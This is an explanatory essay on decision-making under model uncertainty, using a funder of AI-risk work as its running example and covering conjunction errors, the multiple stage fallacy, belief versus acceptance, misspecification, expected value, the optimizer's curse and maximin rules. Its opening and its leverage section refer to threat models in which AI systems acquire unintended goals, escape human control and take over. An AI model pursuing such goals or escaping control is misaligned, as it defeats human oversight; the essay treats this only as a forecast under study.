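# Acting on a worldview you believe is probably wrong in its details

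## What it means to act on a model you do not fully believe

Researchers, funders and policy makers often act on a model that they think is wrong in many of its details. A model here is a simplified account of how part of the world works, precise enough to yield predictions or recommendations. It usually rests on a worldview, a broader set of factual, moral and methodological assumptions that favours some kinds of action over others. When it is reasonable to act on such a model, and how to do so, are questions for decision theory (the study of rational choice) and the philosophy of science. They matter in practice for work on the risks of artificial intelligence, where people commit money and careers based on forecasts that have not yet been tested.

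A funder might think that one published account of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is the best available, and also think that most of its details are wrong. Those details include the year in which AI systems take over most AI research, the training method that leaves them with goals their developers did not intend, and the way they escape human control. The two opinions do not conflict, because "best available" only compares the account with its rivals. Similarly, a forecaster can think 2031 is the most likely single year for some event and still give it only a 15% chance. The funder's decision to pay for work on AI risk needs more explanation.

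### Core and details

The core of a worldview is the general claim that makes it matter for action. Here, that claim is that AI could become powerful enough within a few decades for a loss of control to be catastrophic. The details are the particular mechanisms, numbers and dates.

A person's credence in a claim is the probability she assigns to it, and her credence that every detail of an account is right falls quickly as the number of details grows. Suppose an account has ten independent details and a funder holds each at 80%. Her credence that all ten are right is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so she is about 89% sure that the account is wrong somewhere. Yet she expects eight of the ten details to be right, and the chance that at least seven are right is about 88%. So "probably wrong in its details" can describe a mostly correct account as well as a mostly mistaken one.

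The core does not suffer in the same way because it is a weaker claim. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* has an example from Joe Biden's presidency. That Kamala Harris would become the next president was at least as likely as that Biden would lose office and Harris would become president, since Harris could also have reached the presidency by winning an election. In general a conjunction is never more likely than any of its parts. If the detailed account implies the core, credence in the core splits into two pieces:

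P(core) = P(account right) + P(core, given that the account is wrong) × P(account wrong)

If the whole account has an 11% chance of being true, and its core has a 55% chance of being true even if the whole account is false, then the total credence in the core is about 60%. If the 55% were 10% instead, the total would be about 20%.

The argument therefore depends on how much evidence supports the core independently of the details. A funder who worries about AI only because of one story should worry much less when that story starts to look wrong. One who also relies on broader grounds, such as the general pace of AI progress or the difficulty of specifying goals for a machine, can be wrong about several details and keep most of her concern. A critic can fairly ask her to say in advance which failures would lower her credence in the core, because a core that no failure would count against is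 too vague to guide a grant.

### When multiplying understates a risk

Multiplying the probabilities of an account's parts gives the probability that the whole account is correct, provided the probabilities are the right ones. People also multiply probabilities to estimate whether an outcome will happen at all, and this can make their estimate too low. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how people list the stages on the way to an outcome, assign a probability to each, multiply them, and end up with a small number.

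Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74%. Yudkowsky grants that a low initial estimate might not have been crazy. The gap between 25% and 74% is more telling evidence because it bears on the stage probabilities themselves rather than on one surprising result.

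Yudkowsky traces the error to three habits. People use unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones. They should estimate Trump's chance of passing the fifth stage in a world where he has already passed four, which differs from the world they had in mind. They also overlook other routes to the outcome, so they treat some stages as necessary when they are not. And they avoid probabilities near 100%, so adding stages pushes almost any estimate towards zero. The market price in March implied roughly 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, figures that many careful forecasters would have hesitated to write down.

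Correlation between the ten details can greatly change the chance that all of them are right. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each detail has a 95% chance of being right if it is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each detail still has an 80% chance overall, but if the details are otherwise independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 31%, nearly three times what it would be with no correlation. Without information about how the details are correlated, ten credences of 80% are compatible with any joint probability from zero to 80%.

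Multiplying probabilities is not itself a fallacy, since the probability of several events together does equal the probability of the first times that of the second given the first, and so on. Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later entry in the Arbital encyclopedia, calls the fallacy only "purported". The dispute is about whether people can supply good conditional probabilities, and one election forecast does little to settle that. Critics have brought the same charge against Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk, which also multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps.

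The trick also works in reverse, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. A person who lists many routes to a disaster and slightly overrates the probability of each can make the disaster look likely. Ten independent routes at 3% each give a 26% chance that at least one occurs, while at 10% each they give 65%. A funder who defends the core by saying that things can go wrong in many ways has to watch for this.

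### Inside views and all-things-considered views

So far the funder has had a single credence for each claim. In practice she has at least two. Her inside view is the probability that her own model gives, before any allowance for the model's being wrong. Her all-things-considered view is her final judgement once she has allowed for model error and for what other informed people think. Her model might put the core at 85%. She knows that models of this sort often fail, and colleagues whose judgement she respects are nearer 40%, so she settles on 60%. Some writers call the two figures an "impression" and a "belief". (An inside view in this sense can include base rates, which forecasters usually file under the "outside view".)

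The difference between an inside view and an all-things-considered view matters most when people pool their opinions. Suppose one researcher's own evidence puts a claim at 90%, while two others independently reach 30%. The plain average is 50%. But if the second researcher averages her figure with the first one's and announces only the result, 60%, the third will average 90%, 60% and his own 30%, and get 60%. The first researcher's evidence then has one and a half times the weight it had in the plain average, even though nobody was careless. Reporting both figures avoids the problem, because others can combine the inside views and the person who has to decide can use the all-things-considered one.

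The all-things-considered figure is the natural choice for dividing a budget, since the money is lost whether the error was in the model or in the reasoning that led to it. Working out what a model implies, however, requires setting doubts aside for a time and reasoning as if the model were true. Philosophers have a separate name for this attitude.

### Belief and acceptance

In L. Jonathan Cohen's account, accepting a claim means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. Cohen held that belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. A defence lawyer can accept a client's innocence in court while privately doubting it. Several philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that a belief is correct only if it is true, and one of them, Pascal Engel, uses this standard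 to distinguish belief from acceptance.

In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim you do not believe, and to do so in one context but not in another. He holds that this acceptance is more than supposition or pretence. His argument draws on a theory of planning in which people rely on partial plans, filled in as they go, because they have limited resources and need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. The funder's staff, for example, may need a common date to plan around, so they accept the year in the account when scheduling grants. When she advises her board on how much to spend on AI risk in total, she has no such need and should go back to her credences.

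Bas van Fraassen's notion of acceptance, from the philosophy of science, is a poorer fit. A scientist who accepts a theory in his sense believes it is right about everything observable, but need not believe what it implies about unobservable things. The funder cannot accept the account in this sense, because she expects its dates and events, which are observable, to turn out wrong.

Philosophers disagree over whether a person can accept a claim she thinks is false. Renée Jorgensen treats acceptance as taking a claim for granted, and in her view a person can't do that with a claim she thinks is false. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, starts from the usual description of acceptance as using a claim as a premise in deliberation and action, and allows that people can keep a contrary belief from guiding what they do. The funder needs something like Soter's version to use the account's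 date at all.

Accepting many details at once is risky. Cohen held that a person who accepts some claims is committed to accepting what she can see follows from them. Degrees of belief do not follow this rule, so the funder could be 80% confident in each of ten details but only 11% confident in all ten together. If she accepts each detail as a premise, however, she has accepted the whole set, and her plan then depends on claims she thinks have only an 11% chance of all being true. It is safer to accept the core and only the few details that a particular decision requires.

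### Wrong models and three kinds of uncertainty

People who defend the use of a doubtful model often quote the statistician George Box, who said that all models are wrong. His paper *Science and Statistics* (1976) uses the phrase twice in the section *Aspects of scientific method*, each time to support a piece of advice. Since no amount of elaboration will make a model correct, a scientist should keep the model simple. And since every model has errors, a scientist should look for the ones that matter. Box writes that it is "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". The better-known ending, that some models are useful, comes from his later writing.

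How much an error in the funder's account matters depends on the grant. A date that is wrong by three years hardly affects a programme to train researchers, but it could ruin a project timed to influence a particular law.

Box's examples are also easier than the funder's case. He mentions physicists who treat particles as having no mass and statisticians who assume a normal distribution, which he says never existed in nature. Both assumptions are false, but they give results close to what people observe. Box could tell that they were close because his scientist repeatedly derives predictions, finds where they fail and revises the theory. A funder concerned with events that have not happened yet gets much less of that correction. The statistician David Cox objected in 1995 that just saying all models are wrong does not help, because the word "model" already implies simplification. A model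 needs to capture the important and stable features of its subject, and one cannot tell from the slogan whether a particular model does.

In economics, *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) discusses how to make decisions with models that may be flawed, and later work credits it with distinguishing three kinds of uncertainty. *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2017) defines them. Risk is uncertainty within a model, where the probabilities are known but the outcome is not. Ambiguity is uncertainty across models, where the decision maker does not know how much weight to give each one. Misspecification is uncertainty about the models themselves, which may have flaws that nobody has identified.

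An urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 illustrates the difference between risk, ambiguity and misspecification. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. For a given mixture, the colour of the ball drawn is a matter of risk. The mixture itself is a matter of ambiguity, though the decision maker can at least list every possibility. Misspecification would arise if the description of the urn might be wrong, for instance because someone had added balls of a fourth colour.

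*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from misspecification by what a person expects from further evidence. Under ambiguity, she expects that enough evidence would lead her to one of the models on her list. Under misspecification, she takes the list seriously enough to use it, but without committing to that expectation. The funder's attitude is close to this. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) note that formal decision problems often assume the correct model is on the list, and think this assumption is often questionable.

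The distinction between ambiguity and misspecification is not always sharp. *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021), a paper on financial mathematics, says it "may appear artificial". One can often turn misspecification into ambiguity by adding more models to the list. But a practical difficulty remains, which Hansen and Marinacci describe. Someone who knew exactly what was wrong with a model would repair it, while someone who allowed for every possible flaw would find the model of little use. The funder is somewhere between the two. She is confident that the account contains errors but cannot say which details are wrong, and she still has to decide what to do with her money.

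### A funder's choice between three grants

In a small numerical example, she distinguishes three states of the world: the core and the details are both right (10%), the core is right but the details are wrong (50%), or the core is wrong (40%). These are all-things-considered credences, and they match the earlier arithmetic, which gave the whole account about one chance in ten of being right and the core 60%.

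She can make one of three grants. The Tailored grant funds a project built around the exact mechanism and date in the account. The Broad grant funds work that helps in most worlds where AI is dangerous, such as training researchers and developing general safety tests. The Contrary grant funds a cause that matters most if the worry about AI is mistaken. The payoffs measure the good each grant does, in arbitrary units.

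| Grant | Core and details right (10%) | Core right, details wrong (50%) | Core wrong (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 300 | 10 | 0 |
| Broad | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Contrary | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The largest payoff in the table comes from the grant that depends on the least likely state. Broad is not the best grant in the first or third state, but it is the only one that does some good in all three. Which grant she should choose depends on her rule for weighing these figures and how much she trusts the table.

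She has two reasons to be wary of it. Her advisers may disagree about the 10%, 50% and 40%, which would make this a case of ambiguity. The table may also lack a column it needs. Tailored could draw attention to a dangerous technique and so speed up the development it was meant to make safer. Its payoff would then be negative, and no entry in the table allows for that.

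## Expected value when several models might be right

The usual way to choose between the three grants is to take the table at face value and average. The funder multiplies each payoff by her credence in that state, adds up the results for each grant, and picks the grant with the highest total, which is its expected value. The same rule works for any list of models, provided that no two of them can both be right and that the list has a place for "none of these":

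Expected value = P(model 1) × V1 + P(model 2) × V2 + … + P(none of these) × V0

V1 is the option's value if model 1 is right, and V0 is its value if every model on the list is wrong. Her table has no "none of these" column, so for now the probability that every model is wrong is set to zero.

| Grant | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 0.1 × 300 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 35 |
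| Broad | 0.1 × 40 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 | 28 |
| Contrary | 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 50 | 20 |

Tailored has the highest expected value, although she thinks there is a 90% chance it will achieve little or nothing. A plan built for an unlikely state can be the best if it does enough good in that state.

The result is fragile because 30 of Tailored's 35 units come from one entry. Broad would win if that entry's payoff were below 230 instead of 300, or if her credence in the details fell below about 7.6% while her credence in the core stayed at 60%. A colleague who put the details at 5% would get 20.5 for Tailored and 28 for Broad. The calculation also assumes that the last dollar of a grant does as much good as the first. If returns diminish, splitting the money could be better.

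### Leverage

Tailored does well because the funder's money achieves much more in the first state than in the others. People who work on AI risk, including staff at the large funder Open Philanthropy, often argue the same way about AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability). Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a person's work if a particular scenario occurs. To decide what to plan for, that person multiplies each scenario's leverage by its probability.

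Suppose a researcher gives short timelines a 20% chance and thinks her work would be six times as useful if timelines are short. Multiplying probability by usefulness gives a weight of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for short timelines and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for longer ones. She should therefore lean towards plans for short timelines, even though she expects longer ones. If her work were only four times as useful under short timelines, the two weights would be equal.

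The factor of six is hard to justify. People usually argue that if timelines are short, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem and the risk of AI taking over is higher. Forethought accepts both points but adds others that favor focusing on longer timelines. Longer timelines leave more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would otherwise be. Forethought puts that value 30–50% higher if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2035 than if it does so by the end of 2027, mainly because the faster scenario carries a greater risk that a few people end up with extreme power. At the top of that range, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by six times as much on short timelines would have only four times the leverage, which at the 20% credence above would eliminate the advantage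 of focusing on short timelines.

Forethought calls the note rough, and the percentages in it depend heavily on judgement. The more useful point is that leverage varies with what a person has to offer. Forethought concludes that, for reducing takeover risk, people who can start work immediately have the most leverage towards the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range. Funders have more towards the longer end, because new projects need time before they can spend large sums well. Two people with the same credences can therefore reasonably plan for different dates.

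Leverage arguments are also easy to abuse. A researcher might notice that her project is useless unless governments cooperate, and decide she may as well assume they will. Later she notices that it also needs training methods to stay the same, and assumes that too. After five such assumptions, each with a 40% chance given the ones before, she is planning for a world with about a 1% chance of being real. To match an alternative that works everywhere, her project would have to be nearly a hundred times as useful in that world. She may never make that comparison, because she has stopped tracking the probability. She is also badly placed to take advantage of good luck in the worlds she had thought more likely. The funder's case for Tailored avoids this mistake because it keeps the 10% in the expected value calculation.

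### When the argument behind a number may be flawed

Some of the probabilities in an average come from published arguments, and the figure at the end of an argument leaves out the chance that the argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can matter for very unlikely disasters. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

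P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A risk report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. In one example, that figure is one in a billion. A reader who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, should put the total probability of disaster at just over one in a million. Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

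Ord and colleagues use the safety of particle colliders as their test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. Physicists used the rate of natural cosmic-ray collisions to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, which is far larger than the physicists' bound on the risk.

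The argument was flawed because it treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be alive to observe a world in which the Earth had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this five years after the collider started running. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. So an argument can contain a serious error without the danger being any greater, and the risk depends heavily on P(X given not A).

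That is also the hardest number to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues counted the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths and supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The second term must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They wrote that people have "very little idea" what this chance is, and thought it too bold to assume such a low value without further argument. A physicist could reply that most mistakes in a safety report have nothing to do with whether the Earth is in danger. The formula cannot settle that disagreement, but it does show that the two sides need to argue about the chance of disaster given a flaw.

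Ord and colleagues agree with the objection that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower a probability as easily as raise it. But when an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, almost any other estimate will be higher, so doubt raises it. Doubt lowers probabilities close to 100% and hardly changes moderate ones. They also apply this method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take risk reports at face value, the one in a billion still rises to about one in ten million.

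For the funder, the formula mostly makes extreme estimates more moderate. A critic's model might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. If the funder thinks the model has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the risk is 1% if it is, her own estimate is about one in a thousand. A model that made catastrophe practically certain would need the same adjustment. A second, independent argument for either estimate helps, because both arguments would have to fail to leave it unsupported. The later safety report on the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, each covering the possibility that the previous ones were wrong.

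### The optimizer's curse

Errors in the payoffs cause a different problem. Suppose two grants are each worth 20, and the funder's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 10 or 30. Each estimate is right on average. But she will pick the grant with the higher estimate, and there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is 30. The estimate for the grant she picks therefore averages 25, so she should expect that grant to be worth 5 less than she estimated.

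*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The option she chooses has an estimated value at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. So she overestimates her choice by at least as much as she overestimates the best option. Her overestimate of the best option averages zero, so her overestimate of her choice averages at least zero.

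The optimizer's curse gets worse as the number of options grows. When all the options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.54 with ten. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. In that case, a decision maker would pick the best option 73% of the time.

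It also matters whether the estimates share their errors. If the funder overrates the core, she overrates both Tailored and Broad, and a shared error like this misleads her less about which is better. She also underrates Contrary as a result. Smith and Winkler expect the disappointment to be larger when errors run in opposite directions, so the curse affects comparisons between worldviews more than comparisons within one.

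Their remedy is to start from a prior, a view of how good such options usually are, and to move each estimate towards it, with noisier estimates moving further. Suppose grants of this sort are worth 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The funder's figure for Tailored comes mostly from a guess about one unusual state, so she gives it a standard error of 15, and she gives Broad a standard error of 5. If the prior and the errors are normally distributed, Tailored's estimate falls from 35 to 24.6 and Broad's from 28 to 26.4, which puts Broad ahead even though she has learned nothing new about either grant.

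Ben-Haim asks where the prior for this remedy comes from. A funder with hundreds of completed grants can look at their results, but one who pays for work against an unprecedented event has much less evidence. In practice, people often make rougher corrections. The charity evaluator GiveWell reports in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it mostly deals with the curse by adjusting the main inputs sceptically. It also planned to check more routinely how much its results change when the inputs do.

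### Sequence and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, doubts that adjusting the inputs is enough. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he describes two ways of making a decision. A sequence thinker builds one model, uses a best guess for each part and accepts the result. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several perspectives, such as an expected-value calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, then weighs their conclusions against one another and limits how much any uncertain perspective can count. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as good.

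Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker halves the estimate for vaccines twice. For the space charity, she takes off 95% because the numbers are speculative, then 75%, 80% and 95% for doubts about the organisation, expert opinion and track record. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000. The space charity can still come out ahead because so many people might live in space, and it does whenever its original estimate was more than 2,000 times that of vaccines. The cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in favour of the space charity, but chooses vaccines because the more reliable considerations favour them.

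He prefers cluster thinking for final decisions partly because a single bad input can ruin a long calculation, and partly because successful forecasting systems tend to combine several models and keep any one of them from dominating. If one model disagreed with the rest by a factor of ten billion, the system's builders would suspect a coding error. He also considers a drunk person who finds a clever argument for jumping off something high. Adjusting the argument's numbers would not help much, since the person would be choosing the adjustments while drunk. A fixed limit on what such an argument can justify would be safer.

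*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky, 2014) gives a mathematical version. Karnofsky treats each model's output as a noisy estimate and, in the simplest case, weights it by one over the square of its uncertainty. A model that could be wrong by almost any amount then has almost no effect, whatever it implies. He offers this to clarify his thinking and says it may be badly flawed.

### Objections to limiting an argument's weight

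In the comments on the GiveWell post, Robert Wiblin objected with the example of a cluster thinker who believes that only the solar system exists. She gives the space charity top marks for scale but still prefers another charity. When astronomers discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger, her decision stays the same because the space charity already has top marks for scale. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking makes mistakes rarer but concentrates them in the cases where the most is at stake, so it could improve the typical result while lowering the average. Karnofsky replied that ignoring the discovery might be quite rational, depending on the details, and denied that his method sacrifices the average.

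Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, argued that an uncertain but very important consideration should sometimes outweigh more certain ones, as a possible nuclear meltdown should outweigh several confident observations about what is rude or against company policy. He also worried that an excellently run opera charity could score too well against an average vaccination charity. Karnofsky answered that certainty limits a consideration's weight but does not determine it, so a moderately certain argument can still count for a lot if it concerns something very important. This resolves the worry about the opera charity, but it helps with the meltdown only if the argument that one might happen is at least moderately certain.

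The disagreement is sharpest in a numerical example from Beckstead. One model puts an action's value at 1,000, give or take 10, and another puts it at 10,000, give or take 100. Karnofsky's formula gives 1,089. Beckstead found this far too low and asked why Karnofsky had not used the ordinary rule, which averages the models' values, weighted by the probability that each model is right. If the two models are equally likely to be right, that gives 5,500. Owen Cotton-Barratt added that when two confident models differ this much, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the truth is unlikely to lie in between. Karnofsky defended his answer but agreed that the ordinary rule is correct when the models are mutually exclusive. He intended his formula for overlapping ways of looking at the same question.

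With that concession, the funder can use both methods. Her three states are mutually exclusive, so she should average over them, weighting each by her credence in it. The result, 35, is one estimate of Tailored's value, which she can weigh against other estimates from expert opinion and the record of similar grants.

A more general result shows that both sides must accept something unattractive. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) proves that every theory for valuing uncertain prospects has at least one of three defects. Some theories are reckless, and recommend risking arbitrarily large gains at arbitrarily long odds for something enormous. Others are timid, and give up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The rest allow a person to rank A above B, and B above C, without ranking A above C. Expected value with no upper limit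 on payoffs is reckless, and a strict limit risks timidity. With a 10% state and a payoff of 300, the funder is far from either extreme, and she should worry more about ordinary errors in her estimates.

Karnofsky thinks new ideas are usually flawed but often contain something important. He thinks it makes sense to bet on one when the bet will help test and improve it without crowding out a more promising idea. He and his colleagues started GiveWell in this spirit, expecting many of their own theories to be wrong. On this view, the funder has more reason to choose Tailored if the project would show which details of the account are mistaken, a benefit her table doesn't include.

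### Where the inputs come from

None of these methods can supply the credences it requires. *Probing the Improbable* requires a probability that an argument is flawed, correcting for the optimizer's curse requires a prior, and Karnofsky's method requires a measure of each model's uncertainty. Evidence can narrow the choice of credences. *Probing the Improbable* cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, though this is a loose guide to errors in other fields. On AI timelines, the essay *Broad Timelines* argues that because well-informed people continue to disagree, we should spread our probability over a wide range of years. A funder who accepts that advice could still give the first state a probability of 5% or 10%, and she would choose a different grant in each case.

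The payoff in the "none of these" case is even harder to estimate, because she has to value a grant in a situation she cannot describe. If the unknown effects were the same for every grant, they would cancel out. Ord and colleagues reason this way about dropping a pencil, which seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it. But she already knows one way Tailored in particular could do harm, by drawing attention to a dangerous technique.

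If she gives "none of these" a 10% chance and scales down her other credences proportionally, the three listed states contribute 31.5 to Tailored's expected value and 25.2 to Broad's. Tailored stays ahead unless it does at least 63 units worse than Broad in the unlisted case. If she gives "none of these" a 30% chance, a shortfall of about 16 units reverses the ranking. Rules based only on the worst case or on regret don't use credences, but they still require a payoff for every case they consider.

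## Choosing and learning when every available model is false

A "none of these" case lets the funder allow for error when she averages. But she still has to decide how new evidence should change her credences in models she expects to be false, and whether she should maximise an average over those models.

### Learning when no model on the list is true

Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising credences, compares models by how well they predicted the data. If one model gave the observations twice the probability that another did, the odds between them double in its favour. The rule works the same way whether or not either model is true. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that when every candidate is false, credence concentrates on the least wrong one. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives a modern version of the proof.

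Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and an observer considers only two models, one with a 50% chance of heads and one with an 80% chance. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the data are about 4,700 times as probable under the 50% model as under the 80% model. If she started with equal credence in each, she is now more than 99.9% confident in a false model. Another 100 tosses with the same result would raise the odds to about 22 million to one.

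"Least wrong" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a model that puts the chance of heads at m, this is

Divergence = 0.6 × ln(0.6 / m) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / (1 − m))

The divergence is about 0.020 for the 50% model and 0.105 for the 80% model. On average, each toss moves the logarithm of the odds by the difference between them, 0.0845. A hundred tosses move it by 8.45, which multiplies the odds by e^8.45, or about 4,700. Lucky and unlucky runs matter less as the tosses add up, so the odds grow exponentially.

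If two models are equally wrong, an observer may never settle on either. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from Berk, a coin is fair, but the observer considers only two models, in which the chance of heads is 25% or 75%. Each toss is equally likely to favour either model, so the observer swings forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

Her 99.9% is therefore best read as confidence that the 50% model fits better than its rival. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that people who doubt that the true model is on their list can treat their credence in a model as the probability that it is the best approximation available. This reading creates a problem for the funder's average, because she estimated each payoff by assuming that a model was right. The payoff could be quite different if the model is only the closest of several false ones.

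To find out whether a model is good in absolute terms, she has to test it against the data directly. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), a statistician's online notebook, recommends a measure that Bruce Lindsay and a co-author proposed in 2009. It is roughly the number of observations needed to detect that a model is false. An ordinary test at the 5% level needs about 200 tosses to have an 80% chance of rejecting the 50% model of the coin. A model that the test would not reject even with a million observations is accurate enough for most purposes, even if it is false.

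A better fit does not guarantee better decisions either. Suppose someone offers the observer a bet that costs 55p and pays £1 on heads. The bet is worth 60p on average, so she should take it. She would refuse it if she relied on the 50% model, but accept it if she relied on the much less accurate 80% model.

Armstrong (2025) reviews how statisticians and econometricians deal with false models and finds that they often enlarge the model until they can defend it as correct, then apply the usual methods. This is easy with the coin. If the observer allows any chance of heads between 0 and 1, her credence will concentrate around 60%. It is much harder for the funder, who does not know which way to enlarge her account of AI risk.

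### When a person's choices affect the evidence

The observer's beliefs don't affect the coin's behaviour, but a funder's beliefs determine which projects she pays for, and so which results she sees. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) asks when a false model can persist under these conditions, even with unlimited data and a correct rival model available. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2026.

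In Ba's set-up, a person uses one model at a time and keeps a rival in mind. She switches when the data are more probable under the rival than under her current model by more than a certain factor, and she can switch back by the same rule. A factor of 20 is a common threshold for strong evidence in statistics.

The main example is an artist who chooses an effort level of 0, 1 or 2, where effort is costly. His average sales equal the sum of his effort and talent, multiplied by the demand for art. His true talent is 1, true demand is 2, and his best effort level is 1. He has a fixed opinion of his talent and estimates demand from his sales.

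If he overrates his talent at 2, his sales disappoint him. He blames weak demand and makes less effort, which lowers his estimate of demand further, until he makes no effort and believes that demand is 1. His model then predicts average sales of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2, which matches his true average of (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. His sales therefore give him no reason to change his mind, although he earns 2 on average after costs when he could earn 2.5.

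If he underrates his talent at 0, he eventually gives up the model, however reluctant he is to switch, because no single estimate of demand fits his sales at both effort levels. At effort 1 he sells 4 on average and infers that demand is 4, so effort 2 looks best. At effort 2 he sells 6 on average and infers that demand is 3, so effort 1 looks best.

Ba proves that a person can have some chance of keeping a false model forever, whatever rival it faces, only if the model can lead to a stable situation like the overconfident artist's, in which it correctly predicts the results of the actions it recommends. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The person must also start with enough credence in the estimates that support the equilibrium, which means more than 5% with a threshold of 20. Her chance of keeping the model forever may still be well short of certainty.

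A false model that fails Ba's condition can be displaced by small corrections as well as by a completely different theory. But if researchers consider only corrections of a familiar form, such as new numbers in the same equations, even models that predict badly can survive. A simple false model can also last better than a complicated true one, because its users start with their credence spread over fewer possibilities.

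In an earlier version of Ba's paper, extreme pessimists about the stock market don't invest and never learn that they are wrong, while extreme optimists trade and find out. Likewise, a funder who thinks a line of research is hopeless pays for none of it and sees no results that could change her mind. A few small grants in that area, or another funder's results, would help her learn whether she is wrong. Ba's theorems assume that a person faces the same decision repeatedly and sees the outcome each time, so they describe how a funder could get stuck without showing how often it happens.

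Experimenting does not always solve the problem. Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studies Thompson sampling, a method that picks a model at random in proportion to the learner's credence in it, acts as if it were true and then updates. When no candidate is true, credence still concentrates quickly on a set of the best-fitting ones, but the average loss per decision may never fall to zero, whereas it would if one candidate were true. In Dai's simulations, the method still did fairly well on average loss although its estimates failed to settle on one value, so a learner can make tolerable decisions without ever getting the details right.

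### Maximin and minimax regret

If the funder distrusts her credences, she can choose a grant without them. Maximin, a rule that Abraham Wald developed, selects the grant whose worst payoff is highest. Minimax regret, which comes from Leonard Savage, selects the grant whose largest regret is smallest. Her regret in a state is the best payoff available in that state minus the payoff of the grant she chose.

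| Grant | Worst payoff | Regret if core and details right | Regret if core right, details wrong | Regret if core wrong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Broad | 10 | 260 | 0 | 40 | 260 |
| Contrary | 0 | 300 | 40 | 0 | 300 |

Maximin picks Broad and minimax regret picks Tailored. Both rules are meant for people who lack reliable probabilities, so their disagreement shows that giving up credences does not by itself make a choice safe. Minimax regret picks Tailored because Tailored would produce 300 units if the whole account were right, and it would still pick Tailored if the chance of that were one in a million.

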